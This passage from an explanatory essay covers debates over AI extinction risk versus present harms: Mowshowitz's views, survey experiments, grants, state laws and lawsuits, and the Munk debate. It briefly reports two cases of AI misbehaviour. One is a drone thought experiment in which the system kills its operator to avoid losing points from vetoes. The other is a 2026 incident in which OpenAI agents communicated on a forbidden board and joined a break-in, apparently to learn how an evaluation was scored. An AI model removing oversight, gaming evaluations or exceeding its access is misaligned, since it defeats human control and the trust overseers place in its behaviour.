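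Regulators would begin scrutinizing a model while a company is developing it. AI Now argued that nobody can deal effectively with some risks once other businesses have built the model into their products. Rules on training data could reduce bias and stop companies from using copyrighted work without paying. The center thought that such rules might also help prevent a system from learning the wrong goal, although a system can still do so from data that is fair and fully paid for. It also thought that making companies source their data responsibly would slow down dangerous research.

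Human oversight, which the center took from the draft AI Act, would let a person override an automated decision, which could protect someone whom a biased system has turned down. The center added that a person who stays involved might notice a hazardous system and switch it off before it did harm. This works only if the person can recognize the danger and the system doesn't interfere. *AI #15* discusses an American colonel's story about a drone that killed its operator because it lost points whenever the operator vetoed a strike. The colonel later said that this was a thought experiment and that no such test had taken place. Mowshowitz still thought that a real system might learn to remove a veto if its rewards favoured doing so.

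Mowshowitz complained in a single sentence that the list was aimed mostly at mundane harms, without going through the proposals. His post on the pause letter suggests that the missing measure was a direct limit on training more powerful models, which none of the proposals includes. He considered training the best place to intervene because it requires a great deal of money, expertise and specialized equipment, whereas almost anyone can build on an existing model. His description of the list was accurate, but it was a little unfair as a criticism, since the center had said it was listing measures against present harms and would publish others.

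All three might still be worth having by the standard Mowshowitz gave Hanson. Scrutiny during development is probably the best of them by the standard he gave Whittlestone, because a regulator that can inspect how a company trains a model is partway to being able to stop the training.

### His position in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published another statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. Mowshowitz signed it. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (2025), he also reconsidered the pause letter. He had declined to sign it because of its flaws but had been happy that it existed, and he now wrote of that reaction, "I was wrong." He thought the letter had weakened the CAIS statement that followed, and that opponents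 had spent years using it to attack anyone who worried about advanced AI, as if all such people must have wanted a pause in 2023.

Mowshowitz signed the new statement without objecting that, like the letter, it mixed some near-term risks with existential ones. Its preamble mentions economic obsolescence and the loss of freedom and civil liberties alongside possible extinction. He may have reacted differently this time because the request itself concerns only superintelligence, so nobody would have to prove that an ordinary product is good for jobs. People with very different reasons for disliking superintelligence could sign such a narrow request, and the Center for AI Safety counted five Nobel laureates among the signatories, along with religious leaders and public figures from both left and right.

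By 2026 many Americans were hostile to AI, but Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #156 Part 2* (2026) that this was "mostly for the wrong reasons". He was commenting on a report from Washington by the writer Jasmine Sun, who had found a varied coalition against AI. He said that many of the coalition's concerns were imaginary and that none was about catastrophe or extinction. He thought AI was probably very good on balance up to some reasonable level of ability, but that superintelligence was highly dangerous.

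One of his examples was a popular video about a couple whose well had run dry near a data centre. The video was wrong about AI using up the water, because the centre hadn't been switched on and doesn't use local groundwater. But debris from the centre's construction had still caused the couple to lose their water.

Mowshowitz noticed that people on his own side were correcting such claims, which meant they were defending an industry whose allies were attacking them. Sun credited Andy Masley, who leads an effective altruism group in Washington and worries about AI risk, with writing the industry's best rebuttal of false claims about AI's water use. Mowshowitz wondered how long this could go on. If opponents keep rejecting your peace offers and attacking you for alliances you haven't made, he wrote, you start to think you might as well make those alliances, though he added, "I'm very much not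 there." Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that the movement sounded the alarm before it had built a coalition broad enough to turn people's anxiety and anger into political action.

Mowshowitz refused to join the populists, but he still took seriously what AI was doing to ordinary people. Sun had reported that lab staff sympathized with worries about jobs, education and relationships but said they had no time for policy. Mowshowitz told them to make time, arguing that hundreds of billions of dollars were flowing into the industry and some of it could go toward those problems without slowing the main work.

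He also mostly approved of the platform of Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress, which combined both kinds of concern. It proposed protections for children, privacy and workers, rules on deepfakes and data centres, and independent safety testing of the most advanced models. Mowshowitz wanted more about those models but called the platform solid and balanced. He didn't object to its funding for retraining or its ban on letting AI alone decide whom to hire and fire. But he worried about part of the section on workers, where Bores suggested that AI should for a time need the same licences as a human and that large companies should pay a tax to fund an "AI dividend". In 2023 Mowshowitz had named mass unemployment as something his side must guard against, and these proposals were among the platform's most direct attempts to do that.

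## Whether talk of extinction has taken attention from present harms

The crowding-out claim is that present harms would have received more attention without the talk of extinction, so a rising count of articles, grants or laws about those harms can't refute it alone. Suppose newspapers print 100 articles a month on the dangers of AI, 10 about extinction and 90 about present harms. Then a famous scientist warns of extinction, and articles about extinction rise to 40. If editors have room for only 100 articles, coverage of present harms falls to 60. If the public's new interest leads editors to print 150, coverage of present harms rises to 110, even though its share drops from 90% to about 73%. A critic could still object that it would have reached 120 without the warning.

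With opinions, researchers can get around this problem, because they can show a warning to some people and not to others.

### What five headlines do to people's worries

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. A control group read no headlines. Every other participant read five, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, about its immediate harms or about its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that they would differ in subject but not in tone.

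Participants then rated AI's existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Depending on the experiment, they judged whether AI was capable of causing an outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, which is the opposite of what distraction would produce. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests some results will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, only the first of the two increases for immediate harms remained significant.

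One result favoured the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the corrected result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The third experiment, which Hoes and Gilardi ran partly to check the first two, had more participants and found a rise of 0.11 points that could easily be chance. A rough calculation from their figures gives a range for that effect from a fall of 0.2 points to a rise of 0.4. A small distraction is still possible, but one as large as that measured in the second experiment is unlikely.

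In every group of the third experiment, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely. They rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally.

Mowshowitz called the finding "rather definitive" in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* (2025). He thought it obvious that learning a new reason to fear something doesn't usually make its other dangers less frightening. He also wrote that the existential headlines clearly increased concern about immediate risks, but the third experiment doesn't support a claim that strong. His objection to the claim that people are "more concerned" with immediate risks was better founded, because someone can think extinction less likely than biased hiring, which is already happening, and still worry more about extinction.

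Arvind Narayanan, who had co-written the most detailed attack on the pause letter, responded to the paper in a post that Mowshowitz quotes. He says he was wrong about distraction and had changed his mind more than a year before the paper appeared. He separates the effect on individual opinions, which Hoes and Gilardi studied, from the effect on the coalitions that influence policy. He thinks the worry about coalitions hasn't come true either, because the AI safety and AI ethics coalitions have often benefited from each other's work since 2023 despite being unwilling to cooperate.

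Mowshowitz also argued that attention to present harms crowds out concern about extinction. In his view, concerns about AI ethics had "poisoned the well" for extinction risk, so much so that the Trump administration and many in Congress disliked even the word "safety". He gave no data for this, and the experiments can't provide any. As a commenter on his post pointed out, finding that existential warnings don't reduce concern about near-term harms doesn't show whether attention to near-term harms reduces concern about extinction. Mowshowitz conceded that limited money forces a choice, and that some short-term fixes would not work on more powerful systems.

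A more basic limit of the experiments is that a participant who has just read five headlines can rate every danger highly without giving anything up, whereas editors have limited front-page space and foundations have limited budgets. Hoes was careful about this in the University of Zurich's announcement of the paper, saying only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones.

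Campaigners who want AI regulated because of extinction risk may have a practical reason to talk about present harms too. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public mobilization, and that concern about AI rises when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people and say the results support this.

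### Grants, searches and laws in 2023

Evidence about institutions is weaker because researchers can't run controlled experiments on them. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) takes much of its evidence on institutions from a review that Grunewald published in late 2023. Grunewald, who worked in AI governance and was closer to the side concerned about extinction, looked at policy, internet searches, Twitter followers, funding and the history of environmentalism. He considered each kind of evidence weak on its own.

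On policy, he pointed to President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which addressed bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement even though warnings of extinction had become more prominent that spring. Members of Congress also introduced bills that year on deepfakes, workers' rights and privacy, though introducing a bill takes little effort. The British government's AI Safety Summit that November fits the critics' account better. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and only one with democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organizers said that countries could deal with bias and misinformation through their own laws and existing international talks. Grunewald found this reasonable for a summit, but subjects left to other forums can also lose their place on the agenda.

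The search data covered Google queries from January 2022 onward. Grunewald assumed that general interest in AI drives searches for both existential risk and present harms. After controlling for that interest, he estimated how searches for existential risk affected searches for present harms. For most topics he couldn't distinguish the effect from zero. A rise of one standard deviation in searches for existential risk was associated with a rise of 0.4 in searches for Emily Bender and 0.3 for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. It was also associated with a fall of 0.3 for copyright, a topic far broader than AI, and 0.1 for "AI ethics". Grunewald admitted that any other cause affecting both kinds of search would distort these estimates.

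Bender, Narayanan and Meredith Whittaker all gained Twitter followers unusually fast around the time AI extinction risk was in the news. They may have gained them by attacking the warnings, in which case people were paying attention to the dispute and not necessarily to present harms such as biased hiring software.

Grants are stronger evidence that present harms kept receiving attention. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. It gave DAIR, Timnit Gebru's institute, $1.1 million over two years, after an earlier $1 million over three. On 1 November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms. Foundations can take many months to decide on a grant, so some of these decisions may reflect earlier priorities, but the figures still count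 against the idea that funders dropped present harms as soon as extinction risk became prominent.

The comparison with environmentalism helps defenders of extinction warnings less than they tend to assume. They say that nobody accuses climate campaigners of distracting from overfishing. Grunewald replied that few environmentalists care only about present damage, so hardly anyone would make the accusation. Grunewald added that climate change may have taken attention from air pollution, which contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide.

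### The argument premise by premise

Swoboda and colleagues, who include a researcher at the Future of Life Institute, set out the charge of distraction as a formal argument. The first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects: more hype and investment, technology executives who favour self-regulation dominating public debate, companies steering discussion toward the future, and politicians writing laws for future AI. The second premise is that these effects would distract from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect is happening, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

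Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022 to 2023, reaching $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains this more simply, since its success could have caused both the investment and the alarm. They attribute the executives' prominence to wealth and power, noting that tobacco and energy executives also dominated debates about their products while playing down the dangers. They also cite Gavin Newsom, California's governor, who in 2024 signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. He argued, among other things, that the vetoed bill overlooked the dangers of smaller models.

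They accept that some trade-offs are real. For instance, removing bias and toxic language from training data could reduce present harms without reducing the risk of extinction. But they conclude that the claim of distraction is largely unsupported.

That is a fair verdict on the evidence critics had offered, though it doesn't establish that no distraction occurred. For example, a bill on catastrophic risk was vetoed, but legislators, lobbyists and reporters had already spent months on it, and that time is part of what worried the critics.

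### The case that institutions look the wrong way

The experiments of Hoes and Gilardi concern what the public fears, so they can't refute a complaint about where governments put their attention. El Louadi (2025) makes such a complaint in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, arguing that speculative risks, such as misaligned superintelligence, dominate discussion while observable ones, such as job losses, bias and concentrated power, are neglected. El Louadi wants governments to put the observable risks first. The roundtables at the British summit fit El Louadi's description of the discussion. But extinction could dominate a discussion without taking attention from present harms, if the attention came from somewhere else.

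El Louadi also makes the stronger accusation that mixing the two kinds of risk misallocates resources, helps the largest firms escape regulation and leads the public to accept present harms as necessary to avoid an apocalypse. The paper's example of misallocation is the rising cost of AI research. But companies spend that money on making AI more capable, and hardly any of it would count as spending on preventing extinction.

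The ranking depends on factual claims El Louadi made on 30 November 2025, and a year later several look doubtful. One was that AI progress comes entirely from human researchers and the resources they control. In November 2026, the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*). A narrower claim, that no system improves itself indefinitely without people, has held up better. Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one, and the better model achieved 15% of the human method's gain (*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, 2026).

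El Louadi also wrote that nobody had observed "autonomous strategic awareness" in AI. In July 2026, however, about 700 OpenAI agents joined a break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face, after communicating on a message board they were not supposed to have. According to METR's investigation, they mainly seemed to be trying to find out how an evaluation was scored. The incident was far less serious than extinction, but it was an observed failure to control AI.

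Yearly gains on MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while research spending grew, and this was also cited as a sign of diminishing returns. But scores on a test that stops at 100% have to rise more slowly as they approach it. These points weaken the case for ranking job losses and bias first on the ground that loss of control is purely hypothetical, though they don't make either problem less urgent.

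### The laws and lawsuits of 2025 and 2026

When Swoboda and colleagues collected their examples, they could say that politicians were not writing laws around future AI. Several American states have since passed laws aimed at the most advanced models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Neither law would do much to help someone rejected by a biased hiring tool.

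Regulators have meanwhile been using older laws. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating both companies for possible violations of consumer protection law. The agency reportedly asked for documents on privacy policies, safety incidents and safeguards, so one inquiry covers both a long-standing present harm and the kind of failure that people worried about loss of control want investigated. Narayanan and Kapoor had recommended consumer protection law in 2023 as an alternative to the pause letter's approach.

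Public Citizen and other nonprofits took the combination further on 12 November 2026, when they sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, asking a court in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Some critics believe executives gave those warnings to distract regulators, but the nonprofits are now using them as evidence against the companies.

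These cases show that governments and campaigners can pursue both concerns at once, sometimes with the same statute, but they don't show that work on one takes nothing from the other. An investigator who reads about safety incidents has less time for complaints about hiring software, and a legislature that spent its session on SB 53 might otherwise have passed something on workplace surveillance. A better test would compare states that passed laws on advanced models with similar states that didn't, and count what each did about bias, privacy and deepfakes before and after those laws passed. The results would still be hard to interpret, because a state that is keen to regulate one kind of AI risk is probably keen to regulate the other.

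### The Munk debate

On 22 June 2023, four scientists debated before an audience in Canada whether AI research and development poses an existential threat. Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark, a physicist who helped found the Future of Life Institute, argued that it does. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute argued against them. (She is not the Margaret Mitchell who co-wrote the Stochastic Parrots paper.) Mitchell said in both her opening and closing statements that even discussing the possibility was a dangerous distraction from misinformation and bias.

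Support for the statement fell from 67% to 64%, and Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* lists the sceptics as the winners. The result means little because, as Karl von Wendt explains in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023), the voting system failed at the end and the organizers had to collect the final votes by email. Mowshowitz wrote in his roundup a week later that by all accounts the debate "didn't go great". He was harsher about *Nature*'s editorial, which he said "didn't even pretend to debate".

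Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Munk AI debate* (2023) that the two sides largely talked past each other. He complains that the speakers kept moving from whether the threat exists to when it might arrive, what governments should do and which problems should come first. He gives three replies to Mitchell's charge of distraction. First, by her logic, climate change would be a distraction from obesity, and obesity from the attack on the US Capitol. Second, present and future problems overlap, since both are made worse by how hard it is to see what happens inside a large model. Third, she assumes that the threat isn't real, which was the question under debate. Byrnes puts the chance of extinction from AI within 50 years above 10%. He argues that a risk that high deserves attention even if it does distract from other very serious problems, though a "1-in-a-gazillion" risk would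 deserve none.

The first reply is too quick. A commenter objected that priorities matter a great deal, and imagined a government spending billions to rescue one man from Mars while neglecting cheaper ways to save lives. Byrnes agreed in principle but doubted that Mitchell was trying to rank causes. He suggested the quarrel was partly about status, because promoting a cause raises the standing of the people associated with it, and one group's standing can rise only at another's expense. This would help explain why evidence about grants and headlines has done little to calm the argument. It also fits Whittaker's complaint that the public listened to Hinton after ignoring the women who had spoken up before him.

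His third reply is the strongest, although it is clearest at the extremes. LeCun compared the risk to that of an asteroid wiping out humanity, which Tegmark put at one in 100 million. For eight billion people, that is 80 expected deaths, a small number compared with the harms Mitchell wanted to discuss. Byrnes's 10% would mean 800 million. Another commenter calculated that even a one-in-a-million chance means 8,000 expected deaths. Similar reasoning is behind the title of *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply to *Nature*'s editorial. A third commenter was uneasy about basing decisions on tiny probabilities of enormous losses, since anyone can invent more of them. These calculations also leave out whether spending money would lower the risk. A small danger that people can reduce at little expense may deserve more money than a larger one that nobody knows how to affect.

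Mitchell gave no number, but she expected AI to remain well below human ability for the foreseeable future. Byrnes answered that nobody should be 99% sure that a given advance in AI is more than 30 years away, because 30 years earlier the methods behind today's systems had been an obscure corner of the field. That is a good reason to doubt her confidence about timing. But his 10% also depends on a separate argument, that people would fail to control such systems. LeCun disagreed with him just as firmly on that point, though he thought AI might reach human level within 20 years.
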